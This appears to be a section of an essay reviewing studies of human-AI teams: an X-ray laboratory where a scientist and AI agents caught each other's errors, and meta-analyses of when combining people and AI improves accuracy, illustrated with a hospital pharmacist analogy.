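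### Who caught which errors in an X-ray laboratory

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and a team of AI agents studied films of tiny crystals. The scientist had more information than the agents' explanations alone. A lead agent gave work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The researchers kept every message and traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each recorded error.

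| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections where the scientist caught another participant's error | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Corrections where the lead agent caught another participant's error | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 12% | 12% | 26% |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but, in two of the three sessions, caught about as many of the others' errors as the lead agent did. In the second session, the specialist agents did much of the correcting, perhaps because the lead agent had a smaller working memory and lost track of details about their programs. These corrections also count against the strong version of the shared-error argument. The agents all ran on the same company's platform, yet they corrected one another because each knew things the others didn't.

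The scientist and the agents also caught different kinds of error. The agents usually found problems by reading code and logs, and they corrected the scientist's slips, such as a wrong data folder and a number off by a factor of ten. The scientist looked at the plotted results and asked whether they made physical sense. For example, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist noticed on the map that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. An agent then found that the setting had had no effect.

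Like a pharmacist who trusts the wholesaler's confirmation, the lead agent had made the mistake of relying on the system's report about itself. The scientist checked what had happened.

These are only three experiments with one scientist at one instrument, and AI models did most of the labelling. The percentages in the table also exclude any errors that the scientist and the agents all missed.

### When combining people and AI helps

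People and AI working together have done worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, although the combination should beat either alone if they catch different errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most with older kinds of AI, and found an average gap of 0.23 standard deviations.

The average includes both gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining a person with an AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the usual argument for human review during a flood that only the pharmacist understands, but it is also a reason against adding a weaker reviewer to a stronger system.

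In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 newer papers on people working with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from their first analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI was clearly better than people at tasks that required a decision, while the two were about equal at tasks such as writing. Reviewing is a decision task, so this result counts against human reviewers in familiar settings.

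Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though other differences between the experiments may explain this. For the hospital, dividing the work might mean that the machine reviewer checks doses and quantities while the pharmacist phones the wholesalers, rather than both reading the same order.

It is still hard to know whose verdict to accept when human and machine reviewers disagree. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and one of the models was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the model was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. The researchers tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best available rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers did slightly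 worse on average than relying throughout on whichever was more accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a similar result. Combining human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A machine reviewer that passes the cases it is unsure about to a person will therefore keep many of the mistakes that person could have corrected.

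How much people can add also depends on the subject. In Shi and colleagues' tests, people corrected relatively many of the AI's errors on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. On questions about bias and fairness, the AI was more often right where people were wrong. Help from an AI raised people's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the fairness questions, but one kind of help lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. A hospital would have to measure separately how well its pharmacist and its machine reviewer judge doses, quantities and suppliers.
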